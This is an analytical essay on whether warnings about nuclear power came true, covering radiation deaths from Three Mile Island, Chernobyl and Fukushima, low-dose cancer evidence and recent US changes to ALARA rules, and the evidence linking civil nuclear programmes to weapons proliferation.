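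Suppose an accident gives 100 million people 1 mSv each, about as much as they get from natural sources in four months. The collective dose is 100,000 person-sieverts, and the formula predicts 5,000 deaths. About 20 per cent of Americans die of solid cancers, according to figures cited by the NRC. At that rate, 20 million of these people would die of solid cancers without the accident. The radiation would raise each person's risk from 20 per cent to 20.005 per cent. Chance alone would typically move the total by about 4,000 in either direction, and a small change in smoking habits that raised the rate to 20.1 per cent would add 100,000 deaths. No study could therefore detect the 5,000 predicted deaths or rule them out.

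The ICRP and the United Nations' radiation committee, UNSCEAR, both advise against forecasting deaths by adding up tiny doses across huge populations, because the result depends on an assumption that nobody can test at those doses. This is a good reason to distrust such forecasts, but it isn't evidence that the doses cause no deaths.

### Three Mile Island

The two million people around Three Mile Island received about 0.01 mSv each, or 20 person-sieverts in all. The formula predicts one cancer death among them from this radiation, compared with about 400,000 cancer deaths from other causes. President Jimmy Carter's commission on the accident, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, reached a similar estimate in 1979. Even someone who had stood at the plant's boundary throughout the accident would probably have received less than 1 mSv.

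Researchers who looked for extra cancers anyway came to different conclusions. Maureen Hatch and colleagues at Columbia University modelled where the wind had carried the releases, then compared the estimated exposure with more than 5,000 cancers diagnosed within 10 miles of the plant between 1975 and 1985. In 1990 they reported more lung cancer and non-Hodgkin lymphoma in the more exposed areas, but no link with adult leukaemia or with childhood cancers as a group, the cancers they had most expected to be linked to exposure. They did not consider these results convincing evidence of harm.

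Steve Wing and colleagues at the University of North Carolina reanalysed the same data in 1997, adjusting for cancer rates before the accident. They found that cancer rates rose with estimated exposure, most steeply for leukaemia. Doses as low as the official ones could not have had so large an effect, so Wing argued that the real doses had been much higher. He cited neighbours who remembered nausea, hair loss and a metallic taste. Wing was an expert witness for residents who were suing over the accident.

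Evelyn Talbott and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh followed about 32,000 people who had lived within five miles of the Three Mile Island plant. Through 1998, these residents died of cancer at about the same rate as people in the surrounding region. Rates of a few cancers, including blood cancers in men, seemed to rise with estimated exposure, but the researchers found no consistent pattern.

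The physical evidence favours Hatch and Talbott. Radiation causes hair loss and nausea only at doses hundreds of times higher than the official maximum, and a release that large should have left traces in milk, soil and people's bodies. Lung cancers caused by radiation usually take about ten years to appear, so most of those diagnosed by 1985 appeared too soon for the accident to have caused them. Wing was right that there were few monitors around the plant, but a narrow plume that passed between them would not explain higher cancer rates over a wide area.

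### Chernobyl

Two workers died from injuries on the night of the Chernobyl explosion. Doctors confirmed acute radiation sickness in 134 plant staff and emergency workers, of whom 28 died within months. Researchers can't attribute any other individual deaths to the accident with much confidence.

Chernobyl's largest proven effect on the public was thyroid cancer in people exposed as children. Radioactive iodine-131 fell on pasture, cows ate the grass, and children drank the milk. The thyroid collects iodine, and a child's thyroid is small, so the dose was concentrated. Among people in Belarus, Ukraine and the worst-hit parts of Russia who were under 18 at the time of the accident, doctors diagnosed about 19,000 thyroid cancers between 1991 and 2015. UNSCEAR attributes roughly a quarter of them to radiation, with a range of 7 to 50 per cent, and the rest to better screening and the group's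 ageing. Thyroid cancer is usually curable, and only 15 of these patients had died of it by 2005. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so keeping children off fresh milk for a couple of months would have prevented many of the cancers caused by radiation.

Other cancers are much harder to attribute to radiation, so estimates of the total toll depend on projections. A study of about 110,000 Ukrainian clean-up workers found 137 cases of leukaemia over 20 years and attributed 16 per cent of them to radiation.

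In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and the governments of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, projected up to 4,000 deaths among the 600,000 most exposed people, mainly clean-up workers, evacuees and residents of the most contaminated districts. The World Health Organization (WHO) then projected up to 5,000 more among about five million people in less contaminated districts. Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues (2006) extended the calculation to all of Europe and to 2065. *TORCH* (2006), a report by two British scientists for a Green member of the European Parliament, applied risks of 5 and 10 per cent per sievert to a worldwide collective dose of 600,000 person-sieverts. The Russian biologist Alexey Yablokov and two colleagues published by far the highest of these estimates in 2009.

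| Estimate | People covered | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl Forum | 600,000 most exposed | Up to 4,000 |
| WHO | The above and about 5 million others nearby | Up to 9,000 |
| Cardis and colleagues | About 570 million Europeans | 16,000 (range 6,700–38,000) |
| *TORCH* | The world | 30,000–60,000 |
| Yablokov and colleagues | The world | 985,000 by 2004 |

The first four estimates differ mostly in how many people they include, so they conflict less than they appear to. All of them assume that small doses carry a proportional risk. People who quote 4,000 as the accident's full toll leave out nearly everyone who received a small dose. But the higher totals depend heavily on doses of only about 0.5 mSv over 20 years, which was the average for Europeans in the study by Cardis and colleagues.

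Yablokov and colleagues compared death rates in more and less contaminated regions, rather than starting from doses, and blamed fallout for the difference. But death rates across the former Soviet Union were changing drastically for other reasons, including alcohol and economic collapse. Dividing their total by the worldwide collective dose gives 1.6 deaths per person-sievert. That cannot be right, because most atomic-bomb survivors who received about one sievert lived for decades afterward.

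Even *TORCH*'s upper figure would raise nuclear power's death rate only from 0.03 to about 0.6 deaths per terawatt-hour, compared with 3 for gas and 25 for coal.

### Fukushima

UNSCEAR reported in 2021 that it knew of no harm to Fukushima residents' health directly attributable to radiation, and that any future increase in cancer was unlikely to be detectable. Adults in the evacuated towns received average doses of less than about 6 mSv in the first year. Much of the radioactive material blew out to sea, and the authorities quickly restricted contaminated food.

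The main challenge to this conclusion comes from thyroid screening. Fukushima Prefecture scanned about 300,000 people who were 18 or younger at the time of the accident, and the first round led to more than 100 confirmed cancer diagnoses. In 2015 Toshihide Tsuda and colleagues calculated that this was about 30 times the rate expected from national figures. But those figures come mostly from patients who noticed a lump, while ultrasound finds tiny tumours that might never have caused trouble. The first cases also appeared sooner than after Chernobyl and mostly in teenagers, although the youngest children are the most vulnerable to radiation. UNSCEAR's explanation, that the screening produced the increase, is much more likely.

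In 2018 Japan's government accepted that radiation had caused one plant worker's fatal lung cancer and awarded compensation, under rules that do not require scientific proof.

The evacuation around Fukushima killed far more people than the radiation did. Soldiers and staff moved bedridden patients from Futaba Hospital and a nearby care home, some on bus journeys that lasted hours with little medical help. About 50 patients died during or soon after the evacuation. Shuhei Nomura and colleagues found that death rates in five nursing homes in Minamisoma, north of the plant, rose to about 2.7 times their earlier level in the year after the evacuation.

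Fukushima Prefecture has recognised about 2,300 "disaster-related deaths", from causes such as exhaustion, interrupted treatment and suicide. Some of these people had fled the earthquake or tsunami, so the nuclear accident did not cause all the deaths. But neighbouring Miyagi, where the tsunami killed many more people, recorded fewer than 1,000 disaster-related deaths, which suggests the nuclear evacuation caused most of Fukushima's.

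Staying would also have carried a risk. UNSCEAR estimated that the evacuation spared adults in the worst-affected places up to about 50 mSv. If 100,000 people had received that dose, which is certainly an overestimate of the number exposed to that much, the formula predicts 250 deaths. In hindsight, the evacuation probably killed more people than it saved. Officials in March 2011 could not know how much radioactive material would escape, so ordering people to leave was reasonable. Moving frail patients without medical care was much harder to defend, even given what officials knew at the time.

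### Lost homes and lasting fear

Soviet authorities evacuated about 116,000 people from the area around Chernobyl in 1986 and moved more than 200,000 others in later years. In 2017 Ian Waddington and colleagues compared the life expectancy that relocation saved with what it cost. They concluded that most of the people moved after Chernobyl, and everyone moved after Fukushima, should have stayed at home. Their method puts a price on extra months of life, but someone might reasonably refuse to raise a child on contaminated land whatever the average risk.

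The area that people had to abandon was much smaller than the public had been led to fear. Kenneth Downes of Brookhaven had privately warned of contamination over an area the size of Pennsylvania, and in *The China Syndrome* an area that size could become uninhabitable. Downes was right about the extent of contamination, since Chernobyl left significant caesium on about 140,000 square kilometres of the three worst-hit countries, somewhat more than the area of Pennsylvania. But the zones that Ukraine and Belarus closed cover about 5,000 square kilometres, so the film exaggerated the uninhabitable area more than twentyfold.

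Fear and upheaval also did lasting damage. The Chernobyl Forum called mental health the largest public health problem the accident caused, and described people who saw themselves as helpless victims and expected to die young. About 15 per cent of adults evacuated in Fukushima showed signs of serious psychological distress in the first year, compared with about 3 per cent normally in Japan. The Kemeny commission concluded that the main health effect of the Three Mile Island accident was mental stress.

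In Greece, where the dose from Chernobyl was about 1 mSv, Dimitrios Trichopoulos and colleagues estimated in 1987 that frightened couples had ended about 2,500 wanted pregnancies. Years of warnings that the smallest dose was dangerous probably contributed to their fear, as did governments that hid or confused the facts. The Soviet authorities, for example, waited about 36 hours before evacuating Pripyat, the town beside the burning reactor.

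### Do small doses cause cancer?

The best evidence on radiation and cancer comes from a study of Hiroshima and Nagasaki survivors, which has followed about 86,000 people with known doses since 1950. By 2003 nearly 11,000 of them had died of solid cancers, and radiation accounted for roughly 500 of those deaths. The excess is proportional to dose down to about 100 milligrays (mGy), according to the ICRP, as quoted by the NRC. The gray measures the energy the body absorbs, and for gamma rays 1 mGy is about the same as 1 mSv. Below 100 mGy, chance and small biases make any effect increasingly hard to detect. When Kotaro Ozasa and colleagues (2012) tested for a threshold, a dose below which radiation adds no risk, their best estimate was zero.

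But the bomb survivors received their dose in an instant, while people near reactors receive theirs over years, which gives cells time to repair their DNA. INWORKS, a study of 309,932 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States, was designed to test whether slow doses are safer. In its latest results on solid cancers, published by David Richardson and colleagues in 2023, the death rate from these cancers rose by 52 per cent per gray, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 27 to 77 per cent. A worker with a career dose of 20 mGy, close to the average, would have a risk of dying from a solid cancer about 1 per cent higher than an unexposed worker's.

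The slope for the workers was about as steep as for the bomb survivors. It should have been much shallower if slow doses were much safer. Among workers who received less than 100 mGy it was roughly twice as steep, though that estimate is less certain. In 2024 Klervi Leuraud and colleagues reported that leukaemia deaths in the same workers also rose with dose. The absolute risk was small, about one extra death per 10,000 workers over 35 years.

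INWORKS had no direct records of smoking and could not fully account for asbestos or for neutrons that early dose badges missed. Smoking probably does not explain the result, because leaving out lung cancer hardly changed it. But an increase of 1 per cent is small enough that some other difference between workers with high and low doses could have produced part of it.

Supporters of a threshold point to places with high natural radiation. The coastal sand of Kerala, in India, contains radioactive thorium. Raghu Ram Nair and colleagues followed about 70,000 people there and in 2009 reported no increase in cancer with dose, even among those who had accumulated hundreds of milligrays. The result is evidence against a large effect, but its margin of error extends almost to the INWORKS slope. Some go further and argue that small doses are beneficial, an idea called hormesis. The NRC rejected three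 petitions based on it in 2021, noting that none of the authoritative scientific advisory bodies supported using it to set rules.

Breakthrough Institute's *Drawing the Line* argues that the linear no-threshold (LNT) model should be reassessed because nobody can distinguish the effects of doses below 100 mSv from ordinary cancer. The INWORKS study of nuclear workers weakened that argument. The NRC also cites a 2020 review of low-dose studies, which concluded that any threshold would be no higher than 10 mSv. The evidence therefore supports some risk from doses of several tens of millisieverts, but below 10 mSv LNT is still an assumption. Most people exposed to fallout from Chernobyl received less than 10 mSv.

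### American rules since 2025

In a May 2025 order, President Trump told the NRC to reconsider LNT and ALARA, the rule that doses be "as low as reasonably achievable", and to consider fixed limits instead. He declared that LNT and ALARA "lack sound scientific basis", as Zhang (2026) reports in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*.

Two months later, a national laboratory gave the order scientific support. In *Reevaluation of Radiation Protection Standards for Workers and the Public*, Wagner, Kanter and colleagues (2025) recommended keeping the limit for workers at 50 mSv a year but dropping ALARA below it, and suggested considering a limit of 100 mSv a year in future. According to Nuclear News' *INL makes a case for eliminating ALARA and setting higher dose limits* (2025), they said studies had "consistently failed" to show significant effects below 100 mSv at low dose rates.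 This claim is hard to reconcile with INWORKS, whose workers received low doses slowly. At an NRC meeting the same month, the Union of Concerned Scientists argued that recent studies had strengthened the case for LNT (Lyman 2025, *UCS Perspectives on the Regulatory Application of LNT and ALARA*).

The Department of Energy, which sets the rules for its own laboratories and contractors, acted first. Energy Secretary Chris Wright ended its use of ALARA in a memo of 9 January 2026, according to *DOE kills radiation safety standard* (Camacho, 2026). Wright argued that ALARA relied on a flawed estimate of risk and added needless cost, Facilities Dive reports. A week later, a spokesperson denied that the department had removed or modified its ALARA standards (Exchange Monitor, *DOE denies ditching ALARA; review sought in 2025 executive order*). By July the department had stopped using the principle,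 according to *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (McDermott, 2026).

In its proposal of 15 July 2026, the NRC kept LNT as the best model available and rejected a fixed safe limit for cancer, because there is no scientific consensus that a threshold exists. But it would delete ALARA from its regulations, arguing that plants had come to treat any possible reduction in dose as compulsory. Plants would instead have specific duties that increase with dose. For example, they would have to train workers who might receive more than 1 mSv a year and individually monitor those who might receive more than 5 mSv. Owners could refuse further precautions that cost too much. Zhang reports that the NRC's example of a reasonable ceiling is $5,200 per person-rem, which at the ICRP's risk estimate is about $10 million per death prevented.

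The general limits would stay at 50 mSv a year for workers and 1 mSv for the public, though the NRC could allow higher public doses case by case. The agency would also raise its annual limit on the public dose from radioactive air emissions, from 0.1 to 0.25 mSv. Under LNT, someone who lived at a plant's boundary for 70 years and received the full extra 0.15 mSv each year would have an added risk of fatal cancer of about one in 1,900. Actual neighbours live farther away and would receive much less.

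A worker who received the full annual limit of 50 mSv every year for 20 years would accumulate one sievert, and with it a 5 per cent risk of fatal cancer. Under ALARA, average doses have been far below that limit. The NRC expects that to continue, partly because work in high-radiation areas is slow and expensive. Kathryn Higley, who heads the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, told McDermott that without ALARA the United States might need to adopt the ICRP's lower limit, which averages 20 mSv a year. She also said that ALARA can do harm, because a worker who wears a respirator and full protective clothing to avoid a trivial dose moves more slowly and may suffer heat stress.

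Eleven state attorneys general asked the NRC to withdraw the proposal. In *Comments of the Attorneys General* (2026), they point out that the agency upheld ALARA in 2021 and now cites no scientific publication issued since. They also object that it gives no data on how often it has penalised plants under ALARA or what compliance has cost. The Committee to Bridge the Gap (2026), a campaign group, thinks even the existing limits are far too lax.

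The attorneys general are right that the science has not changed, but the NRC's argument is mainly about how people apply the rule. The NRC's own figures make that argument look less important than the order implied. It estimates that the whole proposal, which includes many changes besides ALARA, would save industry about $9.5 million a year. Even allowing for savings it could not quantify, especially for companies designing new reactors, that is tiny compared with the cost of a single plant. As of 1 September, the agency planned to publish a final rule on 17 February 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance.

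### Gofman and Tamplin's forecast

Gofman and Tamplin's figure of 32,000 extra cancers a year assumed that every American received the legal limit. Since their method was proportional, it is easy to repeat with other doses:

| Dose to each of 200 million people | mSv a year | Extra cancers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Legal limit in 1969 | 1.7 | 32,000 |
| Typical upper estimate for a household beside a modern plant | 0.01 | About 190 |
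| World average from nuclear power (UNSCEAR, 2008) | 0.0002 | About 4 |
| American average from nuclear power in 1970 (National Academy of Sciences, 1972) | 0.00003 | Fewer than 1 |

The doses the public actually received were thousands of times too low to cause 32,000 cancers. AEC commissioner Theos Thompson's estimate of less than one extra cancer a year was far closer to the truth.

Gofman and Tamplin were much more accurate about the risk per unit of dose. They imagined a dose of 340,000 person-sieverts a year. At the modern estimate of one extra cancer for every 100 people who each receive 100 mSv, that dose would cause about 34,000 cancers. Their first estimate was half as large, and Marvin Schneiderman of the National Cancer Institute had called it ten times too high. The evidence available in 1969 did not establish a risk that high, but later follow-up of the bomb survivors has supported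 it.

The forecast was too high even with accidents included. Three Mile Island added about 20 person-sieverts. Chernobyl added about 600,000 worldwide, less than Gofman and Tamplin had assumed Americans would receive every two years from plants working normally.

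## Warnings about the spread of nuclear weapons

Critics also warned that civil nuclear power would help more countries build nuclear weapons. This warning led governments to restrict the trade in nuclear technology, especially plants that make and process reactor fuel.

### From a civil programme to a bomb

A bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. An enrichment plant raises the share of uranium-235 by removing atoms of uranium-238, which do not split readily. The table starts with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, seven of which are uranium-235. Real plants lose some uranium-235, but the table leaves out this loss.

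| Share of uranium-235 | Typical use | Uranium-238 atoms remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | Natural uranium | 993 |
| 4% | Power reactor fuel | 168 |
| 60% | Iran's most enriched uranium | About 5 |
| 90% | Bombs | About 1 |

By the time an enrichment plant has made reactor fuel, it has removed 83 per cent of the unwanted uranium-238 atoms. The same machines can remove the rest if operators feed the uranium through them again. A plant big enough to fuel one 1,000-megawatt reactor could instead make enough highly enriched uranium for about 20 bombs a year.

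The same reactor also produces more than 200 kilograms of plutonium a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants, assumes a country needs about 8 kilograms for a bomb. But plutonium makes up only about 1 per cent of the used fuel, which is radioactive enough to kill an unshielded person within minutes. A reprocessing plant chops up the fuel behind thick walls, dissolves it in acid and extracts the plutonium with a solvent. Workers can handle the separated plutonium with fairly light protection, so it is much easier to steal or turn into a weapon.

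Bomb makers prefer plutonium from fuel that has spent only a short time in a reactor. Power reactors usually keep their fuel for several years, and plutonium-240 builds up in it during that time. This form of plutonium can start the chain reaction too early and weaken the explosion. Plutonium from such fuel can still be used in a bomb, and in 1962 American scientists successfully tested a bomb made with lower-grade plutonium than usual.

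Reactors alone are not enough to make a bomb, because a country also needs a plant to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel. Miller (2017) notes in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that these plants make little economic sense for a country with only a few reactors, so such a country attracts suspicion if it seeks one. A reactor programme can still help a weapons programme indirectly. It trains engineers, gives the government a civilian reason to buy sensitive equipment, and creates a nuclear establishment that may lobby for a bomb.

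### The forecasts

Kennedy (1963) made the best-known forecast of the spread of nuclear weapons in *The President's News Conference*, while answering a question about stalled talks on a nuclear test ban. The forecast had nothing to do with power reactors. The Medford Mail Tribune (1963) reported that the president feared there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970, instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975, "unless we are successful". In a later answer Kennedy mentioned as many as 25 during the 1970s, according to Gard (2012), in *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*.

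People who quote the forecast often drop the condition and sometimes change the numbers. *The End of Nuclear Proliferation?* in The National Interest, for example, says Kennedy predicted 10 to 20 new nuclear states by 1975. By the end of that year, six countries had tested a nuclear device, and Israel had almost certainly built weapons without announcing them. Nine countries have nuclear weapons now. South Africa built six bombs in secret and later dismantled them.

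Other forecasters made similar mistakes. Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, reviewed six decades of forecasts and found that they were far too pessimistic, and that independent experts were further off than American intelligence agencies. Early forecasters assumed that countries able to build a bomb would do so, and paid too little attention to whether they wanted one. They were better at naming the candidates, since every country that built nuclear weapons had been on their lists, but they often got the dates wrong. Five days before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, American intelligence still thought mid-1953 the most likely date. The pessimism outlasted the Cold War. The National Interest reports that experts surveyed by Senator Richard Lugar's office in 2004 and 2005 predicted up to seven new nuclear states by 2016, but none appeared.

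In a mid-1970s study for the American government's arms control agency, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter and colleagues made a more careful argument. They warned that dozens of countries would soon each have enough plutonium in their used fuel for several bombs, and that a country with a reprocessing plant could come very close to a weapon without breaking any rules. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, commits members without nuclear weapons not to build them and to accept inspections. In return, it guarantees them access to civil nuclear technology. It does not forbid them to stockpile separated plutonium, so a country that diverted its stockpile to weapons might be only days or weeks from a bomb when inspectors found out.

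The physicist Amory Lovins went further, arguing in *Foreign Affairs* in October 1976 that efficiency and renewable energy could replace nuclear power. In 1980, he, Hunter Lovins and Leonard Ross argued in the same journal that if every country gave up nuclear power, anyone who tried to buy the ingredients of a bomb would have no innocent explanation.

Wohlstetter's argument was a reason to keep separated plutonium out of commerce, and ordinary reactors could run without it. Closing those reactors, which Lovins's argument supported, would have meant replacing all the electricity they produced.

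### India's bomb and the research reactor

The best evidence for both arguments is India's test of 18 May 1974, when it exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that made no electricity. Canada had supplied the reactor and the United States its heavy water, and India had promised both countries to use them only for peaceful purposes. Neither country had insisted on international inspections. India said it had kept its promise, because the test was a "peaceful nuclear explosion" of the kind that American and Soviet engineers were then studying for digging canals and reservoirs.

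India had separated the plutonium in its own reprocessing plant. According to WISE International, an antinuclear campaign group, the official purpose was to fuel a future breeder reactor, a type that makes more plutonium than it consumes. India already had two American-built power reactors at Tarapur, which were under IAEA inspection, and it didn't use them for the bomb.

The test therefore confirmed the warning about civil technology in general, but not the one about power stations. If Canada and the United States had sold India only the Tarapur reactors, India would have had to find its plutonium elsewhere. But the plan for breeder reactors gave India a civil reason to own a reprocessing plant, which is the kind of cover Lovins worried about.

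### American policy after the test

The main exporters of nuclear technology began meeting soon afterwards to agree on common rules, and became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The United States also tried to stop particular sales by France and West Germany, which in the 1970s were offering reprocessing or enrichment technology to countries that might want a bomb. Miller counts five proposed buyers (Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan), all of which said they wanted the technology for their nuclear energy programmes. In each case the United States blocked at least part of the sale or got stricter safeguards.

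American officials found it awkward to tell other countries not to reprocess fuel while their own companies prepared to do so. On 28 October 1976, five days before the presidential election, President Gerald Ford announced that reprocessing should not go ahead unless there was good reason to think the world could overcome the risk of proliferation. Jimmy Carter, who won the election, went further on 7 April 1977, when he deferred commercial reprocessing indefinitely and refused federal support for a nearly finished plant at Barnwell, South Carolina.

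In March 1978 Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act. Until then, a country that bought an American reactor had to accept inspections of that reactor but could keep its other plants closed. Under the Act, a buyer without nuclear weapons had to open all its nuclear facilities to inspectors, including those it had built itself. The other suppliers adopted the same condition in 1992.

Carter also tried to cancel the Clinch River breeder reactor in Tennessee, which would have run on plutonium. Congress kept paying for it until October 1983, when the Senate voted to end the funding. By then the estimated cost had risen from about $700 million to about $4 billion. Opponents had cited the risk of proliferation, but some of the decisive votes came from conservatives who objected to the expense.

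The antinuclear movement was only partly responsible for these policies. American officials had seen the connection between civil nuclear power and weapons from the start. The Acheson-Lilienthal report, which they commissioned in 1946 to study international control of atomic energy, concluded that bombs and civil uses required the same industry. Wohlstetter was a government contractor who had spent much of his career advising on nuclear strategy. India's test probably did more to change policy than any campaign.

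### What the restrictions cost

Abandoning reprocessing probably saved American utilities money. In 2003 Matthew Bunn and colleagues at Harvard compared the cost of reprocessing used fuel and recycling its plutonium with the cost of buying fresh fuel and burying the used fuel. At a typical price for reprocessing, recycling was worthwhile only if uranium cost more than about $360 a kilogram, and uranium cost about $40 at the time. At the $40 price, recycling added about 0.13 cents to the cost of each kilowatt-hour, or about $7 million a year for a 1,000-megawatt reactor running at 60 per cent of capacity.

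American companies were struggling with reprocessing before Ford or Carter acted. The only commercial plant that ever operated in the country, at West Valley, New York, closed for improvements in 1972 and never reopened because their expected cost had risen sharply. General Electric finished a plant in Illinois but decided in 1974 that it would not work properly. President Ronald Reagan lifted Carter's deferral in 1981, but no company came forward to reprocess fuel.

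The countries that continued reprocessing have had mixed results. France has recycled plutonium on a large scale for decades. Britain closed its main plant for modern fuel in 2018 as customers disappeared. It now plans to treat its stock of about 140 tonnes of separated plutonium as waste. Japan began building a plant at Rokkasho in 1993 and intended to open it in 1997, but the plant's owner announced the 27th postponement in 2024.

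The policy did cause the owners of the Barnwell plant to lose most of their investment, a few hundred million dollars. It also forced utilities that had expected to send their used fuel away to store it at their reactors, which made the lack of a disposal site more obvious. Reprocessing would still have required one, because it leaves highly radioactive waste that also has to be buried.

If nuclear power had expanded as quickly as planners in the early 1970s expected, uranium might have become scarce, and breeder reactors could have been valuable. But American orders had already collapsed by 1975, a year before Ford's statement. The reactors that remained ran on fresh uranium fuel, as they always had. It is therefore hard to attribute any coal smoke, or the deaths it caused, to the American decision on reprocessing.

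American manufacturers may have lost some sales because of export controls, but this effect is hard to separate from the collapse of their home market, which left them with little recent experience to offer. Only four of the 60 reactors under construction worldwide in 2017 were American export sales, according to figures Miller quotes. The decline also reduced American influence over the rules of the trade. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy Cooperation with Foreign Countries* (2014) lists the decline among the reasons the United States had trouble persuading other suppliers to accept stricter controls. Campaigners who helped to stop reactors in the United States may therefore have made it slightly harder to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons.

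### Do energy programmes lead to weapons programmes?

Miller tested the connection between nuclear energy and the pursuit of nuclear weapons by comparing countries with and without energy programmes. A country counts as having a programme if it has a power reactor running or under construction. It counts as seeking weapons once it takes serious steps towards a bomb, such as a cabinet decision or work on technology with no other use.

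Seventeen countries sought nuclear weapons between 1954, when the first power reactor began supplying a grid, and 2009. Ten of them had a nuclear energy programme at some point while seeking weapons, but only five had started the energy programme first: Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan. Of these, only Argentina already had a power reactor running, and historians dispute whether it wanted a bomb. Iran is also a doubtful case, because it had suspended work on its reactor by the time it began seeking weapons. Another 28 countries had energy programmes and never sought weapons.

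Miller then calculated how likely a country was to start seeking weapons in a given year between 1954 and 2000. The last column of the table is calculated from the percentages.

| Country's situation | Years observed, all countries | Chance of starting per year | Weapons programmes started |
|---|---|---|---|
| No power reactor running | 5,606 | 0.25% | 14 |
| Power reactor running | 592 | 0.17% | 1 |
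| None running or under construction | 5,418 | 0.20% | 11 |
| Running or under construction | 780 | 0.51% | 4 |

(Only four programmes appear in the last row, not five, probably because Miller matched each weapons programme with the reactors a country had the year before.)

Countries with operating reactors were slightly less likely to start seeking weapons than countries without them. When reactors under construction are included, countries with energy programmes were two and a half times as likely to start seeking weapons. But these countries also tend to be richer and more industrial, which makes a bomb easier to build. Miller adjusted for this in some models and for political differences, such as rivalries and alliances, in others. The effect was not large enough to rule out chance in any of the nine models, and in seven of them energy programmes were associated with a lower risk.

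In the model that adjusts for wealth and industry, having a reactor running or under construction raised a country's odds of seeking nuclear weapons by 40 per cent, while having an industrial economy multiplied them by about seven.

The finding is weaker than the title of Miller's article suggests, because it depends on only 15 weapons programmes. The unadjusted figures are compatible with anything from a slightly lower risk in countries with energy programmes to a risk about eight times as high. Miller acknowledges that the data are limited, but argues that a strong effect should have produced large positive estimates, and most were small or negative. This is good evidence that power reactors do not routinely lead to bombs, but it does not rule out a moderate increase in the risk.

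Miller also compared success rates among the countries that sought weapons. Four of the nine with energy programmes got the bomb (France, India, Pakistan and South Africa), as did three of the eight without (China, Israel and North Korea). North Korea is hard to classify, since an international consortium briefly worked on a power reactor there in the early 2000s. Counting it as a country with an energy programme makes the success rates 50 per cent with a programme and 29 per cent without. With so few countries, even that difference could easily be due to chance.

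### Why reactors might hold a country back

Miller argues that energy programmes make a bomb easier to build but harder to hide, because they involve foreign suppliers, visible buildings and inspectors, which all help intelligence agencies. Miller examined 60 declassified American assessments of 15 countries' weapons programmes. Analysts underestimated the weapons programme in 15 per cent of the assessments where the country had an energy programme and in 52 per cent where it did not.

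This did not make the assessments much more accurate. Analysts overestimated the weapons programme in 48 per cent of assessments of countries with a nuclear energy programme, and in 15 per cent of assessments of countries without one. They missed fewer dangers, but more false alarms largely offset that gain. The false alarms may still have been useful, since an exaggerated report can prompt an inspection.

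Countries with nuclear energy programmes also have more to lose from seeking weapons, because most power reactors use enriched fuel, which only about a dozen countries make. Among countries seeking weapons, those with energy programmes faced American sanctions in 29 per cent of the years Miller studied, compared with 9 per cent for those without.

Taiwan shows how control of reactor fuel can help stop a weapons programme. In 1977 its officials met to discuss American demands over its nuclear programme. Most thought Taiwan had to accept them, because it expected to get half its electricity from reactors and the United States controlled the fuel. Taiwan gave up its weapons programme soon afterwards, although its dependence on the United States for defence may also have contributed.

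### Fuhrmann and the critics

By contrast, *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) found that countries that received civil nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, particularly if they also faced a military threat. The study covered more than 2,000 agreements between 1950 and 2000 in which one country promised another such help. It found that even training scientists raised the risk.

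The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Fuhrmann counted research reactors, training and other kinds of aid, and more than 20 countries in the data signed agreements about nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. Fuhrmann's research counts CIRUS as civil assistance, but Miller's does not count it as an energy programme. Both findings could be right if knowledge and research equipment help a country towards a bomb while large power stations make it dependent on foreign fuel. Some governments may also have sought civil help because they already wanted a bomb.

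WISE International accuses Miller of emphasising the results that favour nuclear power. It points out that the raw figures show a higher risk once reactors under construction are included. It calls this difference statistically significant, but a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten, which is too often to meet the usual standard.

The group's objection to how Miller classifies countries is stronger. Miller lists Australia as having had no energy programme while it sought weapons, because it never started building a power reactor. But Prime Minister John Gorton wanted one around 1970, and later admitted that he wanted it partly because it could be used to make an atomic bomb. Miller puts Iraq in the same category, though it used plans for nuclear power to justify sending hundreds of scientists abroad for training, and many of them later worked on its weapons programme.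 Counting only countries that had started building a reactor misses governments that used plans for one as cover for seeking weapons.

South Korea is the most disputed case. Campaigners for nuclear power often point out that it has many reactors and no bomb, while North Korea has the bomb but no commercial reactors. WISE International replies that South Korea also sought weapons in the 1970s, and used its plans for nuclear power to justify buying a reprocessing plant from France. The United States threatened to cut off nuclear supplies, Canada threatened to withhold reactors, and South Korea gave up the plant and then the weapons programme.

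The power programme provided cover, as the critics say, but it also gave foreign governments leverage over South Korea, as Miller argues. The threat worked because South Korea wanted the reactors. Without nuclear power, the threat would have been much weaker, though South Korea would also have found it harder to explain why it needed a reprocessing plant. South Korea's interest in the technology continued, and in 2004 the government admitted that its scientists had secretly separated a small amount of plutonium in 1982 and enriched a little uranium in 2000.

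### Did the warnings prevent what they predicted?

Miller suggests that the belief that reactors would spread weapons was partly a "self-defeating prophecy", because it led governments to adopt the controls that kept it from coming true. Kennedy's forecast allowed for this possibility. The world now has nine nuclear states, but that number alone does not show whether the warnings were wrong or the precautions worked. The same problem arises with warnings about reactor accidents.

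The number of countries that tried to build a bomb is a better test. If all 17 that sought weapons after 1954 had succeeded, there would have been 20 nuclear powers, including the first three. That is the top of Kennedy's range for 1975, but the total would have reached it decades later than he feared, because some of the 17 didn't start until after 1975. The precautions could have directly stopped weapons only in the ten countries that have not succeeded.

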